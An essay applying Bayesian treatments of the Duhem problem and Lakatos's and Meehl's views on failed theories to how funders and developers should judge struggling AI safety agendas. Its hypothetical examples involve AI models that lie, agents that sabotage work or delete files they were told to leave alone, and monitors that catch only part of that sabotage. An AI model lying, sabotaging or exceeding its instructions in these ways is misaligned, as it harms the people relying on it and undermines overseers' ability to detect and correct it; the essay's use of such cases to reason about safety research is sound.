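Dorling uses different letters from the earlier Duhem argument. T is the central claim, H is one auxiliary hypothesis, and E is the result that contradicts their joint prediction. He works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9, and 0.2 is odds of 0.25. Odds of x convert back to a probability of x/(x + 1).

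In this form, Bayes's theorem is short. The new odds of T are the old odds multiplied by P(E if T is true) and divided by P(E if T is false). To work out those two probabilities, Dorling makes three assumptions:

- T and H are independent, so learning that one is true would not change anyone's confidence in the other.
- T and H together rule E out.
- If H is false, E is equally likely whether T is true or false. Call this probability k.

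He also needs to estimate r, the share of T's rivals that predict E even if H is true, with each rival weighted by its probability. The rivals include every way T could be false, even theories nobody has thought of yet. The probability of E when T is false and H is true is then r × k.

If T is true, E can happen only when H is false, so its probability is k × P(not H). If T is false, E can also happen when H is true, so its probability is r × k × P(H) + k × P(not H). Dividing one by the other removes k and leaves:

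**new odds of T = old odds of T / (1 + r × odds of H)**

The same steps work for H. If H is true, E requires T to be false and a rival to predict E, which has probability r × k × P(not T). If H is false, the probability is k. So:

**new odds of H = old odds of H × r × P(not T)**

Because k cancels, the precision of the failed prediction makes no difference. Dorling had expected precision to matter, since predictions in physics are so exact, but found that it matters only when a prediction succeeds.

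If no rival predicts the result, r is 0, T's odds stay the same, and H must be false. If every rival predicts it, r is 1, and the first formula reduces to multiplying T's odds by the probability that H is false.

### The Moon's acceleration

Dorling's main example is the discovery that the Moon was very slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers celebrated. Within a few generations, Adams, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune's position, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. Counting the same data as a triumph when they agree with a theory and as a detail when they don't looks dogmatic.

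Here T is Newton's theory, and H is the assumption that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to affect the figures. If the tides slow the Earth's spin, for example, the days get longer and the Moon seems to speed up when astronomers measure its motion in days.

Dorling estimated that an astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6. He put r at 0.02 and thought even that was generous. Most serious alternatives to Newton's theory also implied that the Moon should not speed up over the long run. Some, such as those in which gravity takes time to travel, did imply a speedup, but usually one that was far too large.

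The odds of T start at 9 and the odds of H at 1.5. The new odds of T are 9 / (1 + 0.02 × 1.5), or about 8.74, and the new odds of H are 1.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.003. The probability of Newton's theory therefore falls only from 0.9 to about 0.897, while the probability of the assumption about the earth's rotation falls from 0.6 to about 0.003. If Dorling's estimates are roughly right, the astronomers were being reasonable. They were also right that the tides slow the earth's rotation.

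The probability of the auxiliary hypothesis H can fall further than that of the theory T even when H starts out more probable. Dorling checked this by changing the starting probabilities, which had made H the less certain of the two. With T at 0.9 and H at 0.99, T falls to 0.75 and H to 0.165. With T at 0.6 and H at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, while H falls to 0.067. H falls further in both versions because the theory's rivals could not explain the result either.

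### The same calculation for a young agenda

Suppose the central claim of an AI safety agenda, T, is that a simple probe on a model's activations can reliably detect when the model is lying, even in much more capable models. The team tests the probe on a small model. H is the assumption that this small model lies consistently enough for any probe to detect. The probe does no better than guessing.

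Outsiders gave T a probability of 0.2 before the test, and H gets 0.6, as in the Moon case. But r is very different, because most people who doubted the agenda thought that such probes would not work at all and so predicted this failure. A minority expected the test to succeed, because they thought the probe would work on small models and stop working only once models learned to hide their lies. Suppose the view that predicted failure gets 80% of the probability, so r is 0.8.

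The new odds of T are 0.25 / (1 + 0.8 × 1.5), or about 0.114, a probability of about 0.10. The new odds of H are 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.96, a probability of about 0.49. Confidence in the central claim has halved, and confidence in the auxiliary hypothesis has fallen much less than it did in the Moon case.

Suppose instead that the probe had given a different score each time the team ran it on the same sentence. Neither the team nor its critics would have predicted that, and everyone would suspect the software. If H is now the assumption that the code works, and r is 0.02, the probability of T would stay near 0.195 and the probability of H would fall to about 0.02.

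| Case | T before | H before | r | T after | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory and the Moon | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| Established theory, sceptics predicted the failure | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Young agenda, hardly anyone predicted the failure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.195 | 0.02 |
| Young agenda, sceptics predicted the failure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

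The number that divides T's odds does not depend on how probable T was to begin with. With r at 0.8, it is 2.2 for both the established theory and the young agenda. The sceptics' predictions therefore matter more than the agenda's age. Dorling gives Marx's theory as an example of an older theory that does badly. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall in the long run under capitalism, and they rose. Most rival theories were compatible with rising living standards, so the failure seriously damaged Marx's theory, whatever excuse its defenders found.

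Most AI safety agendas are more like Marx's theory than Newton's in this respect. Their central claim is usually that some method will work. The obvious rival view is that it won't, and people who hold that view expect disappointing results in nearly every test. When someone defends a failed agenda by pointing out that Newton's theory also survived many failures, it is worth asking whether the agenda's failures surprised its critics as much as its defenders.

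A second failure of the same kind, in a test that depends on a different auxiliary hypothesis, divides T's odds by 2.2 again and leaves its probability near 0.05. The figure is slightly lower if the sceptics who predicted the first failure are treated as more credible. Two tests that used the same small model would both fail if that model doesn't lie consistently enough to detect, so on these figures a second failure with the same model would leave T at 0.10. Whether a team should stop at 0.05 also depends on what the agenda would be worth if it succeeded and what another test would cost.

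An agenda's youth can still matter because a new team's tools are often crude, which may lower P(H), the chance that its test worked properly. The next table gives the probability of T after one failure, from a starting probability of 0.2, for different values of r and P(H).

| r | P(H) = 0.3 | P(H) = 0.6 | P(H) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
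| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

When sceptics predicted a negative result, how far it should lower confidence in the agenda depends mostly on how good the test was. Researchers may therefore have a good defence if their test probably could not have worked, which other people can check, but the youth of the field is a poor defence by itself.

### Whether the test could have detected success

Dorling's last example is a test of this kind. Quantum theory predicts certain correlations between measurements that rival theories, called local hidden-variable theories, rule out. The physicist Holt looked for the correlations and did not find them. John Clauser then found them with a slightly different apparatus.

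In Dorling's reconstruction, T is quantum theory and H is the assumption that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough. He initially gives T a probability of 0.45 and H 0.8. An insensitive apparatus would miss the correlations whether or not they exist, so Holt's result lowers the probability of T to 0.14 but also lowers that of H to 0.69. This leaves a chance of more than 30% that the apparatus was inadequate, which Dorling offers as the reason Holt did not publish.

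Trust in Clauser's apparatus starts lower, at 0.5, and his early results still have a 1% chance of being a fluke, but they raise confidence in quantum theory from 0.14 to 0.89. Dorling chose the figures to make this reversal look as strange as possible, although he suspected they were close to the truth. The reversal is rational because a poor instrument easily misses a real effect but seldom produces the right effect by accident. In AI research this difference is smaller, because a team can produce a false success by testing on data that leaked into training or by reporting the best of many runs.

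Clauser also examined Holt's apparatus, found nothing wrong with it, and got Holt's result when he used it. Repeating a failed experiment with the same equipment shows that the failure is repeatable, but the equipment may still be unable to detect a success.

How far a negative result should lower confidence depends partly on the number of test cases, which is the easiest factor to check in a machine-learning experiment. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, and a team tries 100 questions with the method and a different 100 without it. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the team will detect the improvement only about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance, it needs about 1,250 questions in each group. If confidence in the agenda started at 0.2, a null result should lower it to only about 0.18 after the small test, but to about 0.05 after the large one. The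 team therefore has to say beforehand how small an improvement would still matter. It can also make the test more sensitive without adding questions by using the same ones with and without the method.

A strong baseline (the simpler method that a team compares its own with) makes the comparison fair, but a nearly perfect one leaves no room to do better. DeepMind's linear probe was so good that the sparse autoencoders could at best have matched it, though that doesn't explain why they did worse. A team that wants to show an advantage should choose a task on which the simple method is known to struggle. If the team's own method does worse there too, the result should lower confidence more.

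Poor implementation is harder to rule out, because a method with a bug and a method that doesn't work can produce the same scores. Researchers can check for it by planting an effect that the method should find. The team with the lie-detecting probe could train a small model to lie about a known list of questions and check that the probe catches those lies. If it doesn't, the problem may well be in the code, and a failure on a harder case is weak evidence against the method. Poor implementation is also a less likely explanation when the test was run carefully by people who knew the method well and had hoped it would work, as at DeepMind, than when a critic made a quick attempt.

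Finally, the model may be too weak to do what the method needs, as the weaker AI judges in the debate experiments may have been. A team can test the required ability directly, for instance by checking whether the judge can follow a single step of the argument. It can also run the experiment on several increasingly capable models. If the method does steadily better as the models improve, weak models probably contributed to the earlier failures. If its results stay flat, that explanation becomes less likely.

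If a test has a 90% chance of being adequate in each of the four respects, and the four are independent, it has only about a 66% chance of being adequate in all of them. So the 0.6 in the invented example does not describe an especially bad experiment.

None of this requires the test's assumptions to be strictly true. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that scientists use auxiliary hypotheses as tools rather than premises, so the hypotheses have to be reliable but not necessarily true. A negative result on a small model can therefore be informative even though the model differs from a much larger one, as long as a method that works on the larger model would have shown some sign of working on the smaller one.

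### Mayo's objection that the probabilities fit the answer

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that Dorling has only restated the Duhem problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) calls his exercise a "homework problem" of finding probabilities that lead to the verdict scientists had already reached. She points out that if Newton's theory and the auxiliary hypothesis swap places in the calculation, the theory's probability collapses instead. On her view, the hard part is justifying the probabilities, and Dorling's formulas don't help with that.

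Part of this can be answered, because swapping only the starting probabilities is not enough to reverse the verdict. Dorling did almost exactly that when he set T at 0.6 and H at 0.9, and the probability of H still fell sharply. To blame Newton's theory, one also has to claim that the result was much more likely if the theory was false than if the earth's rotation was changing. An astronomer who made that claim about physics would have to name a rival theory that predicted the Moon's acceleration. Dorling also calls his figures "representative surrogates for informal qualitative judgments" and relies only on conclusions that hold when the figures change a lot.

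Mayo's doubts about r are harder to answer. Because r covers every possible rival, including those nobody has thought of, estimating it means guessing what unknown theories would predict. She quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called a closely related question "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future history of science. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends Bayesian methods in general but shares some of this worry. He notes that a genuinely new theory has no prior probability, and he doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

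Salmon suggested comparing two named theories and leaving out the unknown ones. A funder could compare how well the probe's failure fits the claim that probes detect lies with how well it fits the claim that they only pick up unusual wording. This avoids guessing r, but it shows only which of the two claims is better supported, and both could be wrong.

Hartmann's paper also describes an argument that may help in estimating r. Scientists sometimes say that a theory deserves more confidence because nobody has found an alternative despite serious effort. Hartmann and two colleagues proved that this argument can be sound under fairly weak conditions. One must be unsure how many alternatives exist, and must think that a larger number would make the theory less likely to be true and scientists less likely to have found none. The same reasoning suggests that r should be low only if capable people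 have looked hard for a rival explanation of the failure and found nothing. Usually, few people have looked that hard at a young AI safety agenda, so its defenders can seldom claim a low r on these grounds.

Mayo complains that once a result is known, Bayesians have to imagine how surprising it would have been beforehand. People are bad at this, but an AI safety team can avoid it by asking several sceptics to write down their predictions before the test. These predictions won't cover rival explanations that nobody has thought of, but they will stop defenders from claiming afterwards that nobody predicted the failure, and critics from claiming that they all did.

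Mayo would instead investigate each auxiliary hypothesis separately. She would blame the central theory only after the auxiliary has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have exposed any error. She also distinguishes having evidence that an auxiliary is false from being unable to rule that out. Dorling's 0.003 means he was nearly certain that something was affecting the earth's rotation, though he had no new evidence about the earth. Mayo thinks the failed prediction showed at most that astronomers could not yet rule out such an influence.

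Mayo's example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers photographed stars close to the sun to see whether its gravity bent their light as Einstein predicted. One telescope's results disagreed with him, and his supporters blamed a distorted mirror. According to Mayo, people judged that explanation by an analysis of the data, which implicated the mirror, and nobody cared how strongly Arthur Eddington, one of those supporters, believed in Einstein. Dorling disagrees about the evidence. He writes that there was no direct evidence of distortion at the time, but that heat could easily have moved that telescope's images towards Newton's prediction, whereas nothing similar could have moved the other telescope's images towards Einstein's. In both accounts, the argument was about what a faulty mirror would do, which people could assess without agreeing about Einstein.

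Mayo's advice is better than Dorling's for working out what went wrong in an experiment. DeepMind's team learned more by checking whether a shortage of chat data was to blame than it could have from any calculation. But Mayo's rule protects a young agenda too much if funders use it to decide what to support. Such agendas nearly always have some auxiliary hypothesis that has not passed a severe test, so negative results might never count against the central claim. A funder who has to decide this month still needs a rough estimate, and Dorling's formulas at least show which assumptions produced it.

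The formulas can't prevent stubbornness. Someone who sincerely believes that r is 0.02 can see a long series of failures, do all the arithmetic correctly, and lose little confidence. Psychologists commonly regard such resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in human reasoning, and Gershman (2019) uses the Bayesian treatment to understand it. Because consistent beliefs can still include a bad estimate of r, other people need to see the estimate and challenge it.

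### Strevens's objection and predictions that partly fail

The philosopher Michael Strevens, himself a Bayesian, argues in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the Duhem problem has no solution. He objects that the standard calculation mixes together two ways a result can affect confidence in T. The result shows that T and H are not both true, which is the Duhem problem proper, but it may also contain other information that favours T or its rivals.

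Strevens separates them by asking how confidence should change if people learned only that T and H are not both true. When T and H are independent, his answer is the same as Dorling's with r set to 1. In the Moon example, confidence in Newton's theory would then fall from 0.9 to about 0.78, and confidence in the assumption about the earth's rotation from 0.6 to about 0.13. Dorling's version left the theory at 0.897 because it also used the information that Newton's rivals could not explain the Moon's acceleration either. For the invented agenda, the two methods nearly agree, giving 0.09 and 0.10, because most of its rivals predicted the failure.

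A defender of Dorling can reply that a funder wants to know how probable the agenda is given all the available information, and so should not discard any of it. That seems right for funding decisions. Strevens's version is still useful for checking how much of an agenda's protection depends on the claim that its critics were surprised too. If T does well when r is low but badly when r is 1, the team should be ready to defend the low figure.

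Dorling knew that a result can contradict a prediction and still support the theory behind it. His best example is an experiment by Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas, which tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. The predicted effect appeared, but its size was wrong by a factor of two, and nobody could find a mistake that would explain the difference. Physicists still took the experiment as strong support, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect the effect. Quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two.

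In cases like this, the assumption that E is equally likely under T and its rivals when H is false no longer holds, so the short formula doesn't apply. The new odds of T are then the old odds multiplied by:

**P(E if T is true and H false) / [P(E if both are false) + P(E if T is false and H true) × odds of H]**

Suppose researchers predict that their monitoring system will catch 90% of the sabotage that testers plant in a model's work, sceptics expect about 5%, and the system catches half. Suppose also that this result has a probability of 0.5 if the agenda's central idea is right but some auxiliary hypothesis is wrong, 0.1 if both are wrong, 0.05 if only the central idea is wrong, and 0 if neither is wrong. If H, the probability that the auxiliary hypotheses are all true, is 0.6, the result multiplies the odds that the central idea is right by 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.05 × 1.5), or about 2.9. If confidence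 in the agenda started at 0.2, it rises to about 0.42, even though the prediction failed badly.

A reviewer who records only "prediction not met" would lower confidence in this agenda when the evidence supports raising it. The team should therefore report whether the test passed, how large the effect was, and what each side expected. A system that misses half of all sabotage is still not nearly good enough for a developer to rely on.

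## When a young agenda deserves protection

A fall in confidence from 0.2 to 0.1 doesn't tell a funder whether to renew an agenda's grant, because some ideas with a one-in-ten chance of working are well worth another try and others are a waste of money. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much patience a struggling idea deserves. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) includes essays by Popper, Lakatos and Feyerabend, who each defend some stubbornness but for different reasons. The philosopher Larry Laudan and the psychologist Paul Meehl later proposed their own rules.

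### Arguments for patience

Popper writes in his essay that he has always stressed "the need for some dogmatism", although he is best known for wanting scientists to give up refuted theories. His reason is that scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out where the real power of their theories lies. The first version of a method is often the worst one anybody will build, so a team that stops when that version fails has learned very little about the idea behind it.

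Popper thought dogmatism was useful only in a stubborn person surrounded by critics. He made the remark while attacking Kuhn's view that a whole field normally works under a single theory that nobody questions. Popper pitied scientists trained that way and called them victims of indoctrination. He doesn't say how long the useful kind of stubbornness should last.

In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) told listeners to treat young programmes leniently, since they may need decades before any of their new predictions come true. His 1970 essay explains why early judgements are unreliable. For decades the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of tiny particles, lagged behind a rival that described heat without particles, and looked like a speculative way of redescribing known facts. Then in 1905 it explained Brownian motion, the jittering of specks suspended in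 a liquid, and physicists could see that the theory had contained something new about atoms all along.

Lakatos attaches conditions to this leniency. A young programme "should be sheltered for a while" from a powerful, established rival, provided that it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. It may lose several contests with the rival, but Lakatos then expects a new, progressive version to make a comeback. If sustained effort brings no comeback, the programme has lost. He also sees nothing wrong with dropping particular versions quickly, because experiments can often decide between one version of a programme and the next. He never says how long "a while" lasts, and Feyerabend attacked this gap.

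Under Feyerabend's principle of tenacity, scientists choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even when its difficulties are considerable. They may keep it despite "plain and unambiguously refuting facts", and they don't need a testable explanation of the conflict straight away. Lakatos is less permissive and wants each revision to predict something.

The best argument for sticking with a young theory after a failed test is that the sciences the test depends on may lag behind the theory. Testing Copernicus's astronomy with a telescope required assumptions about the atmosphere, moving bodies, and how telescopes and eyes form images. Nobody had reason to expect all of those subjects to improve just when Copernicus needed them. A failed test might therefore show only that a new theory doesn't yet fit the rest of science. Similarly, an AI safety team might find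 a way to make models more honest before anyone can reliably measure honesty.

Feyerabend recognised that if facts can't remove a theory, scientists need another way to get rid of it. He therefore proposed a principle of proliferation, under which scientists develop rival theories that make the old one's difficulties more obvious and offer some hope of solving them. This principle belongs with his principle of keeping a theory despite contrary facts. A funder who quotes Feyerabend to defend a favourite agenda but pays for no competitors is following only the latter, which provides no way to end the agenda.

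Laudan's rule is easier to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, he thought scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is now solving them fastest. A research tradition is his looser version of Lakatos's research programme. He gives no extra credit for novel predictions and is fairly tolerant of ad hoc repairs. Suppose an old approach has solved thirty problems in ten years, but only one in the past two, while a new approach has solved four in the past two years. Under Laudan's rule, researchers should accept the old approach and work on the new one.

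Laudan's rule is hard to apply because it is unclear how to count problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the "problem of the planets", which could count as one problem or eight, and the answer may depend on the research tradition. AI safety has the same difficulty. By late 2020, researchers studying debate had dealt with evasive answers, ambiguous wording and exaggerated probabilities, but not with obfuscated arguments. That is three problems solved and one unsolved, but the unsolved one threatened the whole method. Researchers also tend to solve a new agenda's easy problems first, so its early rate of progress makes it look better than it is. Laudan's rule would work better if the funder named a few important problems at the start and counted only those.

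### Meehl's demand for a track record

Meehl worked in psychology, where theories are easy to protect and hard to test. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he accepts that scientists may sometimes save a theory by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis. He thinks they should do so only when the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning an impressive record, and shows no clear signs of degenerating.

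A theory earns this credit by making correct predictions that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were badly wrong. In Meehl's example, if a theory of the weather predicts rain next April, nobody should be impressed when it rains. It is more interesting if the theory correctly names the five days on which it will rain, and very interesting if it also gets the amount right on each day.

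Near misses can also count in an agenda's favor. Suppose a team predicts that its monitor will catch between 60% and 70% of the sabotage that testers plant, and it catches 72%. The prediction failed, but it covered only a tenth of the possible range and missed by two points, so it supports the team's theory much more strongly than a correct prediction that the monitor would catch at least some sabotage.

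Meehl distrusted vague predictions because in psychology nearly everything is slightly correlated with everything else, which he called the crud factor. When psychologists gave a personality questionnaire to thousands of people, men and women differed significantly on 507 of its 550 items. Someone with no theory who picked an item at random and guessed which sex would score higher would therefore have a nearly even chance of getting a statistically significant result in the predicted direction. AI researchers should be wary of the same problem, since a change to a model's training can easily move some benchmark score by a detectable amount. Correctly predicting that "our method will raise honesty scores" adds little to an agenda's track record.

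Meehl was partly concerned about wasted effort. In another paper of the same year, Meehl (1990) asked when the evidence for a theory justifies amending it, and when psychologists should "give it up as a bad job" and work on something else. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* describes his approach as combining Popper's falsificationism with Lakatos's idea of progress. However, Meehl and Lakatos give opposite advice about young ideas.

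### One agenda, two verdicts

Suppose a team of researchers thinks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can learn to forecast its own actions, and that the forecasts could warn people before it does something harmful. Nobody has tried this. The team trains a small coding agent and tests whether its forecasts give warning before it deletes files it was told to leave alone. They predict the forecasts will catch at least as many of these deletions as a simple filter that looks for deletion commands. When both raise the same number of false alarms, the filter catches 80% of the deletions and the forecasts catch 55%.

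Before the test, the team wrote that its first suspicion if the test failed would be that a small agent behaves too erratically to forecast. It now wants to try a larger agent. It also predicts that the forecasts will catch some harmful actions that the filter cannot detect because they involve no deletion command, such as overwriting a file with blanks.

Lakatos would probably protect this agenda, because catching 55% of the deletions would be a decent start if the filter did not exist, and the next version predicts something that the rival approach gives no reason to expect. Meehl would not, because the agenda has made only one prediction, which failed by a wide margin, so it has no record of successful predictions to justify defending it.

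To compare the drawbacks of each policy, suppose a funder supports 100 new agendas, 20 of which are sound. The other figures are those used earlier for the lie-detecting probe. Each test has a 60% chance of being adequate, and an inadequate test always produces a failure. When a test is adequate, every sound agenda passes, and so do 20% of the unsound ones, because some ideas work on small models but break down later. Agendas that fail get a second test that depends on different auxiliary hypotheses.

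| | Sound agendas | Unsound agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 |
| Pass the first test | 12 | 10 |
| Fail the first test | 8 | 70 |
| Fail the first test, then pass the second | 5 | 8 |

Meehl's rule, applied strictly, drops all 78 agendas that failed, including 8 of the 20 sound ones. A new idea has no track record, so the rule allows people to try it but drops it after one failure. The rule would also have counted against some famous theories. Lakatos points out that the moon's motion contradicted Newton's theory when the theory appeared, and that a distinguished physicist "refuted" relativity in the year Einstein published it.

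Lakatos's rule has the opposite fault. It could keep all 78, 70 of them unsound, because a capable team can nearly always design another version that predicts something new. A funder who relied on this rule alone would mostly be funding teams for their ingenuity. Lakatos admits that a programme with talented, imaginative supporters is very difficult to defeat. Rubin (2025), who compares him with Popper in light of failed replications, notes that theories are not logically refutable under Lakatos's approach.

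The table also suggests when each of them is right. Giving all 78 failed agendas a second test recovers about 5 sound ones, or one for every 16 tests, while testing 100 fresh ideas finds 12, or one for every 8. Meehl's advice to move on is good if a funder has plenty of untested ideas as promising as the old ones once were, but if the field has few such ideas, moving on means giving up on the problem.

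The quality of the tests can reverse this comparison. Suppose the first test had only a 30% chance of being adequate. A failure then lowers confidence that the agenda is sound from 0.2 to about 0.16. If the team can now run a test that is 90% likely to be adequate, the chance that the agenda is sound and passes is about 14%. The chance for a fresh idea facing an ordinary first test is 12%, so the agenda that failed is slightly more likely to succeed.

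These figures are invented. They are based on every test requiring the same resources, and they exclude the harm done by unsound agendas that pass. But they show that neither "be patient" nor "demand a record" is a good rule for every failed agenda.

### Conditions for protection

A reasonable policy has to let a new idea fail without letting every failed idea continue. The arguments above support five conditions for that.

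The agenda needs a stated core. Popper defended dogmatism because it lets people discover how strong a theory is, which they can't do if the theory changes whenever it fails. If the forecasting team decided after the test that its real idea had always been to make agents more predictable, the funder should judge that as a new agenda.

A young agenda also needs a plan for revision that its researchers wrote before the failure. A new agenda has no successful predictions yet, so the nearest it can come to Meehl's track record is evidence that its researchers foresaw where it might go wrong. The forecasting team named the small agent as the first thing it would suspect, before it had any reason to make excuses. That deserves much less credit than a risky prediction that came true, because listing likely difficulties is easy, but it does distinguish the team from one that found its explanation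 afterwards.

This condition should allow unplanned ideas. Lakatos describes how Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom predicted spectral lines that never appeared, a problem nobody had planned for. Wolfgang Pauli then proposed his exclusion principle, which explained the missing lines, reshaped the theory behind the periodic table and predicted facts that were then unknown. A funder who had held the programme to its original plan would have missed this. A good late idea should compete for support as a new proposal rather than inherit protection from the plan it replaces.

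A young agenda deserves protection only if it has a feasible next test. Lakatos liked the story of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return 72 years ahead and was proved right long after his death. An AI safety funder can't wait that long. Feyerabend's point about lagging sciences is useful here, though it supports a slightly different conclusion from his. If nobody can test an honesty method because nobody can measure honesty, the funder should usually pay for the measurement first. This would help every agenda that aims at honesty, including the rivals of the one that failed.

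The agenda must offer a large gain if it turns out to be right. With the figures in the table, a second round of tests is worth running only if recovering a sound agenda is worth more than about 16 tests. A method that would keep very capable systems under control may easily meet that threshold, but a small improvement to an existing filter may not. Teams tend to describe the largest possible gain, so a funder should ask what the next version would be worth if it worked only as well as the team expects.

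Finally, few rivals should be doing better at the same problem. Lakatos wanted to shelter young programmes from stronger rivals, but he also observed that competing programmes usually begin with different parts of a subject. Newton's early theory of light dealt with refraction, the bending of light as it enters glass or water, while Christiaan Huygens's dealt with interference, the way waves reinforce or cancel each other. Comparing them on refraction alone would have been unfair to Huygens. Similarly, the filter's advantage at catching deletion commands matters less if the main worry is harm that nobody thought to list. But if some other monitor already catches files being overwritten, the forecasting agenda has lost most of its case for protection.

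An agenda should have a stated core, a plan and a feasible test, because without them another year of work would teach the funder little. The size of the gain and the strength of the rivals are matters of degree, and a very large gain can justify supporting an agenda that has several good rivals. The forecasting agenda does well enough on these conditions to deserve one more test on a larger agent, but nothing about it yet justifies a five-year programme.

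Debate in 2020 is a harder case. It had a stated core, theorists could try new protocols with little effort, and the possible gain was very large. But it had no plan for what to revise and in what order, and by Meehl's standard it had very little record of successful predictions. The better protocols and more encouraging experiments that followed make the decision to continue look reasonable, although the lack of a plan was still a flaw.

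### Why protecting research does not protect a safety claim

Lakatos and Laudan both distinguish pursuing a research programme from accepting it. In a footnote to his 1970 essay, Lakatos defines rejecting a programme as deciding to stop working on it, regardless of what anyone believes. AI developers need to keep this distinction strictly, because an assumption that is harmless in research can be dangerous in a decision to release a model.

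Suppose the forecasting team blames its failed test on the agent being too small. In research, this guess leads to the next experiment, and if it is wrong, the team has lost a few months. Now suppose a company wants to release a powerful agent and argues that forecasts will warn its staff of harmful actions. If the company dismisses the failed test with the same explanation, it is using an unchecked guess to support a claim about public safety.

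A low chance of success can also justify funding an agenda without justifying reliance on it. If the agenda has a 10% chance of being right, a grant may be worthwhile as long as success would be worth more than ten times its cost. A company that relied on the same idea would have a 90% chance of depending on something false. Its overall risk would be higher still, because even if the central idea is right, the company's monitor could still fail because of a bug, a badly chosen threshold or an agent that behaves unlike the ones in training.

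Meehl's demand for a track record is too strict for deciding what to study, but it makes much more sense for deciding whether to rely on a safeguard. It should be stricter still for that purpose, because a near miss can support a theory without supporting the safeguard based on it. If a theory predicts that a monitor will catch 99% of sabotage attempts and it catches 93%, scientists have good reason to take the theory seriously, but the monitor misses seven times as many attempts as the company planned for.

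Laudan's rule for acceptance is too weak for a release decision because it only compares the available research traditions with each other. That may be enough for astronomers, who need some theory to calculate with and can reasonably use the best one they have. But a developer can choose not to release the system. Even the best available monitor might miss half of all sabotage, which would be too much to justify release.

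A company can check whether it is relying on a protected method by removing the method from the argument for release and seeing whether the argument still holds. If it does, the company can run the method alongside its other safeguards and record what it would have flagged, which gives the researchers realistic data at little risk. The method's alarms can prompt extra checks, but a lack of alarms shouldn't lead anyone to skip a check they would otherwise have made. If the argument fails without the method, the company is relying on the method, regardless of how it describes it.

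Keeping the funding decision separate from the release decision also protects the research. Leniency toward a young agenda makes sense largely because a funder can stop paying later. Once a company has built a release around a method, admitting that the central idea is wrong could mean withdrawing a product, and the people best placed to notice the problem may work for that company. Lakatos thought it was honest to stick with a struggling programme as long as its supporters kept the record public. For an AI safety agenda, the people who decide on releases should see that record, including the failed tests that the funder chose to overlook.

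The hardest case is one in which every available safeguard comes from a young agenda. Discounting them all would leave no safety argument for release, and a developer may object that a less careful competitor will then release a similar system with no safeguards. That could sometimes be a good reason to go ahead, but it has no bearing on whether the safeguards work. A developer who relies on it should say openly that the argument is about competition, instead of presenting an unproven method as evidence of safety.

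## What happened to earlier programmes that failed at first

People who want to protect a struggling research agenda often compare it to a famous theory that failed a test and later turned out to be right. Whether the comparison helps depends on what the theory's supporters blamed for the failure, how long the recovery took, and how much of the original theory survived. In the best-known cases, these details are less reassuring than short retellings suggest.

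### The moving Earth and the missing parallax

Copernicus knew that nobody could see parallax, the yearly shift of the nearer stars. He rejected the assumption that the stars were fairly close and argued that the missing shift proved their "immense height".

The claim that the stars were too far away to show parallax looked like a bad excuse at the time. *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory* (Graney, 2011) explains why. To the naked eye, stars look like small discs. Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer with the best instruments of his age, measured the brightest ones at about two minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), or a fifteenth of the moon's width. He saw no parallax, and he would have noticed any much larger than one minute. The Earth's orbit would therefore look at most one minute wide from such a star. The star looks two minutes wide from the Earth,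 so it would have to be at least twice as wide as the whole orbit, and hundreds of times wider than the sun. If the Earth stood still, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn and be slightly smaller than the sun.

Copernicus's followers had no good answer to the objection about star sizes. Christoph Rothmann asked what was so absurd about a star as big as the Earth's orbit, since God could make stars any size. He later switched to Brahe's theory. Galileo replied in 1624 that stars look much smaller through a telescope, but *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) explains that the telescope also made parallax easier to detect, by about the same factor. Since there was still no parallax, the stars had to be even further away, and their calculated size was as enormous as before. In 1651 the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli reviewed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus. According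 to Graney's *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), he thought star sizes were one of the few decisive arguments.

The discs were an optical illusion. Jeremiah Horrocks had watched the moon pass in front of a group of stars and seen each star vanish at once, whereas a real disc would have faded gradually. His observations appeared in print shortly after Riccioli's book, and by the early eighteenth century some astronomers had accepted that the discs were not real. Copernicus had therefore identified the faulty assumption, but his defence also depended on a second assumption, about how eyes and telescopes form images, which nobody managed to check for a century.

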